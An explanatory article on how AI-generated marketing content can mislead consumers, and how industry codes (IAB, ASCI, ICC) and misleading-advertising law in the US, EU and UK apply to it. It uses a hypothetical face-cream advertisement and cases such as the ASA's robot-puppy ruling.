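# Ethical Frameworks and Regulation of AI-Generated Marketing Content

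## How AI-made marketing is produced and where it can mislead

AI-generated marketing content is advertising, product images, reviews, posts and sales messages that generative AI has made in whole or in part. Generative AI produces new text, pictures, sound or video from a written instruction (a prompt) or from a sample, such as a photograph or a voice recording. A marketing team can use it to make anything from a headline to an entire film. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a US trade body for digital advertising, gives the example of a video that the financial exchange Kalshi generated from a text prompt (IAB, 2026).

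Advertisers misled people long before AI, and the existing rules against doing so still apply. The main change is that AI makes marketing cheaper and faster to produce. A firm that once had to hire an actor, book a photographer and wait for a customer to write a good review can now generate all three in an afternoon, and so can a fraudster. The rules that apply to this content include industry codes, the law on misleading advertising, duties to label AI content, technical standards for marking files, consent rules for faces and voices, data protection law, and the obligations of online platforms.

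Marketers have adopted generative AI quickly. In the CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report* (2026), 308 marketing leaders at for-profit US companies reported in January 2026 that generative AI was used in 22.4% of their marketing activities, up from 7.0% in 2024. Only 14.6% of those approached replied, and nearly all of them rank as vice-president or higher, so the figure reflects what senior people believe happens in their departments. Use looks even more common in video. IAB's *2026 Digital Video Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 360 US advertising buyers, each with at least $1 million in advertising spending in 2025. Nearly two in three of these buyers use generative AI to make video advertisements, according to IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026).

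Both samples lean towards large American spenders. The EU's statistics office, which counted all kinds of enterprise with ten or more staff, found that 9.5% used AI to generate pictures, video or audio in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

### An invented advertisement

Suppose a cosmetics company hires an agency to make a short social media video for a face cream. The woman who presents the cream does not exist; the agency generated her with AI. A voice cloned from recordings of a real dermatologist explains why the cream works, reading a script the dermatologist never spoke. An image tool has altered a close-up photograph of the jar and a user's skin so that the cream looks thicker and the lines around the eye look shallower. A text model wrote the five-star customer review below the video. The platform shows all this to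 people whose browsing suggests they have been reading about wrinkles.

Every part of this example is plausible. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) describes an operation in Brazil that used fake footage of the model Gisele Bündchen to sell a nonexistent anti-wrinkle kit, and that moved more than R$20 million before the arrests. The invented company poses a different problem from these scam advertisers because it has a real cream, a real address and a reputation to lose, and it may well think it has done nothing unusual.

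### The hands it passes through

AI-made marketing starts with the model provider, the company that trains the AI model. The provider decides what the model can produce and which requests to block. For example, it may let customers clone any voice from any recording, or require them to show first that the speaker agreed. Few advertisers use the model directly. Most use an advertising tool built on one or more models, which offers a choice of presenters and voices and exports video in the right shape for each platform. The tool's maker chooses which presenters and voices to offer and whether to embed a hidden mark of origin in each file.

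The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use such a system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, illustrate the distinction with examples. A firm that offers an image generator under its own brand is a provider, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. A firm also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's generator, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's transparency duties apply to finished systems and do not explicitly cover the general-purpose models they are built on. If one company trained the model and another sells the advertising tool,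 the seller must therefore mark the output, while the Commission only encourages the model's maker to build marking in.

The agency's staff then write the prompts, pick the presenter's age and accent, supply the cloned voice's script and discard the versions they dislike. Because the agency decides whether and how to use AI, it is the deployer in the face-cream case. Its animators and freelancers work under its instructions, so they are not separate deployers. Agencies do a lot of this work. Respondents to The CMO Survey send about a third of their digital marketing to outside firms, and those in consumer packaged goods, which includes face cream, send 55%.

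The advertiser decides what the advertisement claims, what evidence supports the claim and whether the finished video runs, but it may know little about how the video was made. On the European Commission's reading, a company that commissions an advertisement and makes no decisions about the agency's use of AI is not a deployer under the EU AI Act. A cosmetics company that asks for "a video" could therefore have a different status from one that asks for "a video with an AI presenter and this doctor's voice". The trade body IAB is stricter with its members. According to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (2026), version 2 of the IAB's disclosure framework, released in August 2026, does not allow the organisation that creates the advertising to delegate its accountability. Agency and client may share that accountability where the agency makes the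 content. The framework is voluntary, so for now this is a view about good practice.

The platform decides what advertisers may upload, what they must declare about it, and which viewers see it. Most advertisements arrive through a self-service page where the advertiser uploads a file, picks an audience and pays. Faked endorsements come through the same page, and Rijo notes that the platform reviews the advertisement or the account afterwards. A platform that only shows other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. One that also offers advertisers its own image generator is a provider of that generator, since a company can hold several roles at once.

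Sometimes nobody can check a finished advertisement in advance because software assembles or generates its parts when a viewer's page loads, so two people can see different presenters or different words. Volume can also make checking impractical. PPC Land mentions a Cadbury campaign that produced 130,000 different AI videos for local businesses in India, too many for agency staff to watch. For ads whose parts do not exist in advance, the trade body says the advertiser should set disclosure rules for the whole system and let the software apply them to each output. This approach depends on the software sorting the outputs correctly.

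The viewer, at the end of the chain, decides whether to believe the presenter, whether to click and whether to buy, with almost none of the information that everyone earlier in the chain had. When deployers judge whether content would pass as authentic, the European Commission wants them to consider the people likely to see it, including children, the elderly and others with little knowledge of AI, rather than a hypothetical average person.

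### Kinds of content

A **synthetic performer** is a realistic AI-generated human who is not recognisable as any particular real person. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, found a TikTok account, WellWithHer, full of AI-generated women crying. In one post, a woman cries in bed over a loving message from her sister, who has discovered her weight-loss injections. Below the message is a reminder from an app called Enzo that her next dose is due. In another post, the message is from a daughter. An **AI influencer** is a synthetic persona that posts on social media and promotes products in this way.

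A **digital replica** copies a real person's face, voice or body. In August 2025 David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague that he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference so that he appeared to talk about something called "thermometer leg". The charity Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) traced a set of such videos that sent viewers to a supplement seller, which denied any link to them. Boucher (2025) reported in *The Independent* that TikTok at first found no breach of its policy but later removed the videos.

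In everyday speech, a deepfake is AI-made media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, as the professor's video does. The AI Act's term, "deep fake", covers more. The European Commission includes realistic depictions of people, objects, places and events that could plausibly exist, if they would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The face-cream presenter can therefore be a deep fake even though she copies nobody. Talking mice in a cheese advertisement cannot be one, because they could not plausibly exist.

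An **altered product picture** can also be a deep fake. The Commission's hypothetical examples include an AI-generated picture that makes a product look more appealing or better in quality than it is, in a way that could mislead. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deep fake, provided that the picture does not mislead about the car. IAB draws a similar line in its own hypothetical examples. A retailer that generates pictures of its furniture without photographing it should say so, but a retailer that puts real supplement bottles into AI-generated kitchens need not.

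A **generated review** is praise that software has written in a customer's voice. The WellWithHer captions show the effect, whether a person or software wrote them. They tell a user's story in the first person, but the user in the picture never had that experience. The deep-fake rules don't cover written reviews because the legal definition includes images, audio and video but not text, so the review under the face-cream video is not a deep fake, no matter how false it is.

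**Generated text** includes the headlines, product descriptions and emails that make up the bulk of marketing. The practical issue is whether a person reviews it before publication. In a survey of about 300 marketers by the software firm Ahrefs, 7% of those who use AI publish mostly unedited AI content, and only 3% trust AI text without human review (Rijo, 2026, *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content*).

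Unlike other AI-made marketing, a **sales chatbot** replies to customers. They can ask it anything, including whether a cream is safe to use with a prescription drug, and nobody at the company approves each sentence in advance. IAB says chatbots that simulate a human conversation inside an advertisement need a label. The European Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating or buying. It says they should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

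### Four ways to wrong someone

Any of this content can be harmless. The harms it can cause fall into four types, and a remedy for one often does not address the others.

Marketing images made with AI can mislead viewers about a product. If an image tool removes the wrinkles from a face in a skin cream ad, for example, viewers may believe that the cream removed them. Advertisers misled people in this way long before AI, and the belief is false whether or not AI was used.

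A viewer can also be wrong about who is speaking. Laura Protzmann, a lawyer at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, argues in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026) that even a synthetic performer who copies no one may mislead if consumers reasonably take the performer for a real person speaking from experience. A cream might work exactly as the performer describes, but the viewer would still be trusting the description because it seemed to come from someone who had used the cream.

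Using a person's voice or likeness without consent wrongs that person, even if the ad misleads nobody. If the dermatologist never agreed to the cloned voice, the advertiser has taken something from the dermatologist even if every word of the script is true and every viewer knows the voice is a clone. Protzmann points out that even a replica made with full consent can break advertising law, for example by recounting an experience the person never had.

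The use of the viewer's data differs from the other problems because the ad itself may contain nothing false. For example, a platform or advertiser can infer from someone's browsing that they worry about ageing, then choose when to show them an ad, and perhaps who presents it, accordingly. IAB's *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (2025) treats unfair collection, profiling and discrimination as special considerations when advertisers use AI to sort people into audiences.

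| Part of the face-cream advertisement | Kind of content | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The presenter | Synthetic performer | Viewers think that a real user is speaking |
| The dermatologist's voice | Digital replica | Viewers think that the doctor recommends the cream; the doctor may not have agreed |
| The close-up of jar and skin | Altered product picture | Viewers expect more of the cream than it can do |
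| The five-star review | Generated review | Viewers think that a buyer wrote it, and that the cream worked for that buyer |
| The choice of audience | None (targeting) | The advertiser exploits what viewers' browsing reveals |

### Material, label and mark

A false detail in an advertisement counts as deceptive only if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. An AI-generated sky behind a jar of wrinkle cream may not matter to anyone, even if everyone believes it is real, but shallower wrinkles are close to the whole reason for buying the cream. In AdExchanger's *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point*, Caroline Giegerich, who led the trade body's work on disclosure, points out that cereal advertisements use glue for milk. She calls the line between enhancement and deception the "core tension" in writing such standards.

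The trade body defines "materiality" a little differently, by whether the use of AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. Some viewers would buy the face cream just as readily if they knew its presenter was invented, so her being invented is not material to them in the ordinary sense. She still needs a label under the trade body's test, because viewers would take her for a human being.

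A disclosure label is a statement that viewers can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video. A machine-readable mark is a watermark or a piece of metadata (data stored inside the file) that people cannot see but that platforms, regulators and researchers can detect with the right software. These marks can be lost, since re-saving, compressing or screenshotting a file strips its metadata, as PPC Land notes. The European Commission says explicitly that a deployer, such as an agency using an AI tool, cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark in place of a label.

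Even a clear label can only correct a viewer's belief about how the video was made, and perhaps about who is speaking. It does not help the dermatologist who never agreed to the video or the viewer who was shown the advertisement because of their browsing history, and it does not make the picture of the skin any more accurate. Protzmann gives the example of a virtual influencer who announces "I am human" above a caption reading "AI-generated". The advertisement is deceptive even though the caption is accurate.

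## Ethical principles and the industry codes built on them

Suppose the cosmetics company removes the misleading parts of its advertisement. The close-up of the skin is now an accurate photograph, the dermatologist's voice and the five-star review are gone, and the presenter says only what the company can prove about the cream's ingredients, price and directions for use. The presenter is still not a real person, and nothing on the screen discloses that. People who write advertising codes disagree about whether the company is still doing anything wrong, and the labels they ask for depend on their answer.

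Keeping quiet is different from deceiving. A company that never mentions which camera it used is only keeping quiet. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson describes deception as intentionally causing someone to hold or keep a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A lifelike AI-generated presenter causes viewers to believe falsely that a real woman said these words. The agency picked a realistic woman rather than a cartoon mainly because people respond to her as they would to a person. This makes it less convincing for the company to say that it only wanted a pleasant face at a low price and never cared what viewers thought about her. Failing to mention that she isn't real is therefore closer to deception than failing to mention the camera. Whether this particular false belief matters is harder to settle.

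### Is the silence wrong?

Many in the industry think the use of AI matters only when it is material, meaning that it could change what people buy. The case for this starts from what buyers and sellers owe each other. The philosopher David Holley argued in "A Moral Evaluation of Sales Practices" (1986) that an exchange is acceptable when both sides understand what they are giving and getting, nobody forces them, and both are able to judge rationally. On this view, if a face cream does what an AI-generated presenter says it does, a buyer who thought she was real has lost nothing. Theodore Levitt, a marketing professor at Harvard, went further in "The Morality (?) of Advertising" (1970), where he defended embellishment as a legitimate purpose of advertising and one that audiences want. Advertisers also leave a great deal undisclosed already, and Caroline Giegerich of the IAB told AdExchanger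 that they don't label every Photoshop filter.

The advertiser decides what would change a buyer's mind, and it gains by deciding that nothing would. PPC Land reports that the trade body, arguing against universal labels, cites a New York University study in which disclosing the use of AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%. But that drop suggests that AI use affects people's decisions, which is roughly what "material" means. Defenders of this approach can answer that a click is not a purchase, or that the label itself puts people off, as a warning on a harmless food would. They may be right, but an advertiser that simply assumes so has a conflict of interest.

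Others hold that viewers have a right to know when a person on the screen is invented, whether or not it affects what they buy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an argument of this kind in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. He compared fake people to fake money and wanted laws against both making them and passing them on. A single forged banknote may do little noticeable harm, but enough of them make people unsure which notes are real. On this view, the face-cream company harms the next advertiser who films a real customer, and the viewers who no longer believe that customer. This harm can't be detected by checking whether one advertisement changed one purchase.

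Advertising used invented people long before AI. An actress in a 1990s face-cream commercial had a script, heavy make-up and a retoucher, and viewers had no right to her biography, which raises the question of why they should be told now that a presenter is AI-generated. One reply is that the actress had real skin with the cream on it. But her skin matters only as evidence about the product, so this reply depends on what affects a purchase, and it doesn't help with products like car insurance. A better reply limits the right to cases that resemble conversation, because Dennett worried above all about machines that pass for people in conversation. A presenter who looks into the camera and asks viewers to take her word comes fairly close to that, while a blurred figure at a bus stop behind a car does not.

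The simplest rule is to label every use of AI. South Korea has gone a long way in this direction, after a wave of advertisements with deepfake celebrities and made-up experts. According to IAB, a revision of the country's telecommunications law requires labels on all AI-generated photos and videos in advertisements, whether or not they could mislead anyone. A major advantage of such a rule is that advertisers no longer decide which uses need a label. It also serves people whose objection to AI has nothing to do with the product being advertised. Some would rather not buy from a company that has stopped hiring models, and they cannot act on that preference without a label. A universal rule could also prevent what researchers call the implied-truth effect, in which people tend to find unlabeled content more credible when other content carries a label.

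That last advantage holds only while nearly everyone obeys. Swindlers will not label their deepfakes, and viewers who have learned to expect labels may trust the swindlers more. Labels also lose their effect with repetition. AI video is already common among large advertisers, so a universal label would soon appear on much of what people watch, and it would describe a tidied-up shadow and an invented doctor in the same words. In the IAB (2026) press release on its updated rules, Giegerich says that "labeling everything teaches consumers to ignore labels".

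Surveys don't settle the dispute. In the trade body's own research, more than half of consumers wanted brands to disclose when an advertisement was fully AI-generated or used AI imagery or video. But people usually say yes to more information when they give up nothing to get it. The same research found that 73% of Gen Z and Millennial consumers said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or have no effect. That figure combines two different answers and relies on people's predictions of their own behavior.

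For the face-cream presenter, the right to know is the stronger argument, provided that the rule covers only realistic people who address the viewer. An official can check compliance with such a rule almost as easily as with a universal one. The rule doesn't depend on the advertiser's guess about what buyers care about, and it doesn't require labels for AI-generated shadows and skies. It wouldn't address a retouched picture of the jar, but no label can fix that.

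### The international code and the IAB test

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, has published an advertising code since 1937, and self-regulatory bodies in many countries base their own codes on it. Its oldest requirement is that advertising be legal, decent, honest and truthful. According to IAB, the 2024 edition calls for case-by-case disclosure where AI materially alters how authentic something appears, rather than blanket labels. An international council of self-regulatory bodies recommends the same approach in its guidance, *Beyond Simple Labelling*.

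The American trade body turned that principle into a procedure in January 2026 and issued a second version on 18 August. An advertiser first asks whether the content is advertising. Under the January text, the rules cover paid, sponsored and brand-controlled content, but not ordinary social media posts unless someone reuses them as advertisements. They clearly cover the face-cream video.

The advertiser then applies three criteria, which PPC Land sets out from the August version. Deception potential means that a reasonable consumer could be wrong about the nature, origin or authenticity of what they see. Material impact means that the AI affects how the advertisement represents the product, its performance or its popularity, in ways that influence purchases. Expectation alignment concerns whether the content goes beyond what consumers would reasonably expect from ordinary production. This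 allows for Levitt's defence, since viewers know about lighting and make-up. The cleaned-up presenter clearly meets the deception criterion and arguably fails to match expectations, but she may have no material impact.

In practice, a list of triggers for each format spares the advertiser much of this reasoning. A consumer needs a label for:

- images and video that someone generated from a prompt, even if people edited them afterwards, unless they are obviously unrealistic;
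- realistic synthetic people in leading roles;
- the voice or likeness of a dead person, even if the estate agreed;
- a living person's replica in an event that never happened, even if that person agreed;
- chatbots that consumers could mistake for human staff.

The list of exemptions is just as long. Colour correction, dust removal, cartoon mascots, background music, generic voiceovers and invented faces in a crowd need no label, and text generally doesn't either. More surprisingly, an authorised clone of a living person's voice or face in a standard endorsement is also exempt. A celebrity who agrees to a digital replica can therefore appear to praise a drink without ever having spoken the words, and the advertiser need not tell the audience. The reasoning seems to be that viewers already discount a celebrity's scripted praise, and that the celebrity has at least approved it.

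Some of these results depend more on the tool used than on the test. The furniture retailer needs a label for its AI-generated pictures, but a rival that builds the same unreal room with older computer graphics does not, though both pictures would mislead customers equally. In an example from the January text, IAB exempted a hotel that uses AI to deepen the sunset and remove tourists from footage of its property. IAB's reason was that editors could do this before AI, but a guest who booked hoping for a quiet beach might disagree with the exemption.

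The trade body has also corrected one of its examples. In January it called for a label on an example in which a racing champion's authorised voice clone boasts of a track record in a car the champion never drove. A label could not fix that, because the boast itself is false. In the August version, the champion did win the race, and the clone narrates a recreation of it as though it had been recorded that day. The only false belief is about how the recording was made, which a label can correct.

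For advertisers that conclude they need a label, the January text preferred words, such as "AI-generated person", on screen from the first frame until the synthetic figure leaves. It allowed an icon instead only where text would seriously weaken the advertisement. Since August, American advertisers have been free to use either a text label or a standard sparkle icon. This loosens the rule, because viewers must already know what the sparkle means. Advertisers should also record inside the file, in separate fields, whether the use of AI met the threshold and whether they applied a label.

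The August rules give advertisers 60 days to name a disclosure lead, according to PPC Land. This person trains colleagues and answers questions, but is not meant to approve every advertisement. In January, IAB thought firms could do more in the same 60 days. They could adopt both the visible labels and the hidden records, keep notes on their use of AI, standardise their label wording and add a short checklist before launch. The checklist has four questions: was AI used, which tools, does the use trigger disclosure, and is the label present and visible? Most of this is easy for a large company, but deciding whether a use triggers disclosure is hard, and the checklist doesn't explain how to do it.

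### India's three tiers

The Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI) is a self-regulatory body that, unlike the American trade body, rules on complaints. It published its *Draft Guidelines for Responsible Labelling of Synthetically Generated Content in Advertising* (2026) in May and took comments until 13 June. According to Business Standard's *ASCI issues guidelines for labelling synthetically generated content in ads* (2026), the council released the final guidelines on 29 September, and they take effect three months later, at the end of December 2026.

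The draft sorted AI use by risk. High-risk content broke the code even with a label, medium-risk content needed a label, and low-risk content did not. To decide whether a label was necessary, advertisers were to ask whether AI that is central to the message misleads people about the product's claims, performance or benefits, and whether leaving its use undisclosed would create a false impression of those claims or benefits. But the council already prohibits any advertisement for which the answer to the first question is yes. Both questions also concern the product, so an invented presenter who says only true things about it would not need a label under this test. Yet the council's list of content that must be labelled includes virtual influencers and ambassadors. The list therefore comes closer to a right to know than to the materiality standard used in the test.

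The final version keeps the three groups. According to Business Standard, fabricated testimonials, misleadingly exaggerated results and likenesses used without consent remain prohibited. Advertisers must label synthetic influencers, as well as a real person's replica in personalised messages, even if that person consents. The council narrowed at least one labelling rule. The draft required a label for any realistic event or setting created entirely with AI, whereas the final text covers fabricated events or settings that could affect how consumers understand the product.

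The presenter meets the American test on two grounds: the agency generated the video from a prompt, and she is a realistic synthetic human in the leading role. It makes no difference that her script is innocent. In India, much depends on whether a presenter who has no name or social media account and appears in one video is an "influencer" or an "ambassador". If she is, she needs a label. Otherwise the general test applies, and the agency can argue that nobody's decision depends on her.

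The gap widens when she talks about herself, for example by saying that the cream softened the lines around her eyes. In India this is a fabricated testimonial, and labeling it doesn't make it acceptable. Under the American framework she needs the same label as before, and the advertiser must check consumer law to learn that it can't use the claim at all. The trade body does warn that disclosure doesn't excuse deception, but an agency that follows only the four-question checklist could complete it and still publish a false claim.

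| What the presenter does | American framework | Indian guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the cream and claims no experience of it | Label | Label if she counts as an influencer or ambassador, or if silence could mislead buyers |
| Says the cream softened her own wrinkles | Label, with the false claim left to the law | Prohibited, with or without a label |
| Poses as a doctor who recommends the cream | Label, with the false endorsement left to the law | Prohibited explicitly in the draft; probably a fabricated endorsement under the final text |
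| Stands in the background of a crowd | No label | No label if she is mere decoration |
| Replicates a real woman who agreed to an ordinary endorsement | No label | Label if the message is personalised, or if silence could mislead buyers |

The labels also differ in wording. The Indian draft suggests "Audio/Video created using AI", which describes how the company made the clip. "AI-generated person" is better because it makes clear that the woman in the clip does not exist.

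### Company pledges

Some brands have promised more than any code requires. In April 2024 the soap and skincare brand Dove pledged never to use AI to represent real women in its advertising. Aerie, an American underwear brand, promised in October 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. Both promises extend older ones. Dove had built its marketing around "real beauty" since 2004, and Aerie gave up retouching its models in 2014.

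The reasoning behind these pledges addresses a harm that a case-by-case test misses. One flawless invented face may not change anyone's purchase, but thousands of them can change what people think skin looks like. A label offers little protection, because a viewer can know that a face is artificial and still compare her own with it. The pledges are also good business for brands that sell themselves on real bodies, which is a reason to expect them to last but to doubt that many competitors will copy them. They are also narrow. Unilever, which owns Dove, makes product pictures from digital copies of its packs, and a promise about how women are shown doesn't cover those pictures. The pledges have some force because customers may rely on them, so a company that quietly breaks one risks a case for misleading customers.

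### How a code works without legal force

A self-regulatory body depends on the advertisers, agencies and media companies that fund it and agree to follow its decisions. A case usually starts with a complaint from a viewer or a competitor, though staff also look for problems themselves. The body asks the advertiser to respond and supply evidence for its claims. A panel or a staff lawyer then compares the advertisement with the code, and the body publishes the decision, naming the company. An advertiser that loses has to change or withdraw the advertisement. If it refuses, media companies may stop carrying the advertisement, and the body can refer the case to a public regulator. In the United States, the National Advertising Division refers such cases to the Federal Trade Commission. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority can turn to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce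 consumer law. Canada's industry body, Ad Standards, works beside the Competition Bureau, which can bring civil or criminal action over misleading marketing, as Ad Standards' *Influencer Marketing Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) explain.

These bodies can also act where nobody has been deceived. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a British ruling against an app that invited users to upload photographs and generate a video of themselves kissing a celebrity. Viewers knew the kiss was fake, so no disclosure rule would have caught the advertisement. The authority found it harmful and offensive because it encouraged people to treat real women as objects.

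Nobody hears complaints under the American framework, and the trade body concedes that it has no power to enforce the rules. The trade body plans for platforms to compare the two fields in each file and flag any advertisement that met the threshold but carries no label. That would catch careless advertisers, but dishonest ones can record that the threshold was not met or leave the fields empty. MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* raised the cynical reading that the industry wrote the rules to keep regulators away. The trade body is fairly open about this, recommending early adoption in its January text partly as a way to avoid regulatory mandates. Labelling laws had still taken effect in New York, California and the EU by August, and the trade body now describes its rules as a baseline that gives way to them.

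Few advertisers seem to label AI content voluntarily. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the voice-technology company Resemble AI flagged AI media in 3,379 advertising files from Facebook and Instagram, and only two disclosed it. Detection software makes mistakes, and many of those files may have been exempt under the industry's own rules, but these factors don't come close to explaining such a low figure.

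Bodies that do hear complaints also have trouble with compliance. In December 2025 the Indian council's chief executive, Manisha Kapoor, said that a significant number of influencers still ignored its existing disclosure rules, according to Storyboard18's *Influencer marketing sector demands attention* (2025). Rulings also come after people have seen the advertisement. *Misleading Health Ads* (Singh, 2026) reports that all 60 completed cases in the council's latest review of nutraceuticals (supplements and foods sold for their health benefits) required changes. The claims included weight loss and anti-ageing effects. The council did not disclose whether people who had already bought the products received a correction or a refund.

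## How the law on misleading advertising applies to AI-made claims, reviews and endorsers

A self-regulatory body can make an advertiser withdraw a misleading advertisement, but a public authority can also make the advertiser pay. The general laws on misleading advertising in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't mention AI, and they apply in the same way whether a photographer or an image generator made the picture. The face-cream company can therefore break these laws even if it follows every rule about AI, and using AI does not in itself break them.

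### What a regulator has to show

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. An advertisement is deceptive if it contains a material claim, picture or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the advertiser intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if its small print is accurate. The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including claims about safety and about how well a product works.

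The FTC can win a case without proving a claim false, because an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. For health claims, that means competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, restated both requirements in an April 2026 statement accompanying the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026). If the face-cream company had no adequate evidence when it released the video, it broke the law even if later tests show that the cream works.

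In the EU, authorities apply the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 through national laws. The directive distinguishes misleading actions from misleading omissions. A misleading action gives consumers false information, or presents correct information in a way likely to deceive them, about listed subjects such as a product's benefits and the results to expect from using it. A misleading omission leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

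In both cases the authority must also show that the practice is likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts as such a decision. By the same reasoning, clicking through to an online shop could count too. Where a trader aims at a particular group, the authority considers an average member of that group. The platform showed the face-cream video to people who had been reading about wrinkles, so the relevant viewer is someone already hoping for a remedy.

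The UK's equivalent since April 2025 is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which keeps the EU's distinction between misleading actions and misleading omissions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the use of AI may be material information that the advertiser should disclose if it would affect how consumers understand the product or influence their decision. Otherwise, the advertiser typically has no duty to disclose it.

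The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's self-regulatory body, applies its own code alongside the Act. The code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for factual claims before publishing them, so the ASA can rule against a company simply for lacking that evidence.

| Rules | What the authority must show | What a first breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | A material claim, picture or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or the advertiser had no reasonable basis for its claim | An order to stop, sometimes with refunds; fines if the company breaks the order |
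| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The advertisement is likely to deceive average consumers or leaves out information they need, and is likely to change a transactional decision | Orders and fines under national law |
| UK: 2024 Act | Much the same as in the EU | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| UK: advertising code | Consumers would understand the advertisement to make a factual claim that the advertiser can't prove | Withdrawal of the advertisement |

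### The altered close-up

Viewers will expect the cream to reduce lines around the eye as much as the altered close-up shows, so the picture is a claim about how well the cream works. The FTC presumes such a claim is material, and EU and UK law treat expected results as one of the main things a trader must not misrepresent. The company would need evidence that the cream reduces lines by about as much as the picture shows, so a study that found a slight improvement would not be enough.

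The thicker-looking cream is a less clear case. Its texture matters if buyers treat richness as a sign of quality, as many buyers of expensive creams probably do. But an authority would have to argue this, while it would hardly need to argue that the wrinkles matter.

The ASA published advice on such cases in May 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* gives the example of an AI-generated picture of a cosmetic's effect that doesn't match real results. The ASA considers such a picture likely to be materially misleading, even if the advertiser discloses that AI made it. It recommends that advertisers ask whether the audience is likely to be misled if they don't disclose the use of AI, and then whether the disclosure would clarify the advertisement's message or contradict it.

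The second question is why a label can't correct a false claim. The words "AI-generated image" would leave viewers believing that the cream has this effect, while "you will not see these results" would contradict the picture, and regulators judge the overall impression. Under the ASA's *Don't gloss over the facts*, which covers make-up and beauty advertising, advertisers may use filters as long as they don't exaggerate what the product does, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce the advertiser's responsibility. The principle also applies beyond pictures. CMS's *ASA upholds complaints against four misleading product review websites* describes a site that posed as an independent reviewer. The site added an "advertorial" label and removed its references to independent testing, but the ASA still upheld the complaint.

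A label can help when the claim is true and only the picture is artificial. Suppose a sound study found that the cream made lines 10% shallower on average, and the agency used AI to show exactly that. The picture would give buyers an accurate idea of the product, but without a label they would think it was a photograph of someone's skin.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial claimed that a shaving cream could soften sandpaper enough to shave it, and appeared to show a razor doing so. The surface was actually plexiglass with loose sand on it, because real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking. The Court held that an advertiser can't secretly use a mock-up as visual proof of a claim, even if the claim is true. It accepted that a film crew could use mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio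 lights, unless the advertiser invites viewers to judge the ice cream's texture from the potato. The face-cream close-up invites the same kind of judgment. A clear note that the picture is a simulation based on average results would correct the only remaining false belief.

Many uses of AI need no label under these laws because they don't affect what buyers think they are getting. The ASA's examples are removing unwanted background elements, improving the weather and changing a facial expression. Baker McKenzie gives the example of a generated background unrelated to the product's performance. The ASA's *Write a useful article helping marketers with tips for using AI* adds that advertisers are far less likely to mislead if their use of AI is trivial and doesn't exaggerate anything.

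Whether a detail is trivial depends on the product. The sky hardly matters behind a jar of cream but can matter a great deal in a hotel's advertisement. The EU's separate duty to label deep fakes, covered in the next section, can apply even when omitting the label would not mislead anyone about the product.

### Rulings on AI-made pictures

The clearest recent ruling concerns a paid Meta advertisement for a robot puppy, which a company called WiggyDog ran in January 2026. In the video, puppies climbed out of a toy box, wagged their tails and licked someone's hand, while a voice-over said the toy was so realistic that it had fooled a vet. The ASA received 22 complaints. WiggyDog replied that it had discontinued the advertisement, but supplied no evidence of what the toy looked like or could do. The ASA ruled the advertisement misleading on 25 March, according to Osborne Clarke (2026).

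The ASA described the footage as showing "real and/or AI-generated puppies" and didn't need to decide which, because a film of live dogs would have misled buyers in the same way. This makes enforcement easier, since a regulator that had to prove the use of AI would depend on detection software or the advertiser's honesty. Jessica Tye, who manages regulatory projects at the ASA, drew the same conclusion in ITV News' *'Robot puppy' Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled*: "We don't need AI-specific rules".

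The ruling did much less for people who had already paid. ITV bought the toy from TikTok's shop and found that it could move backwards and forwards and squeak. One buyer got a refund, but others who had ordered from different websites were still trying to get their money back. Meta removed the advertiser from its platforms.

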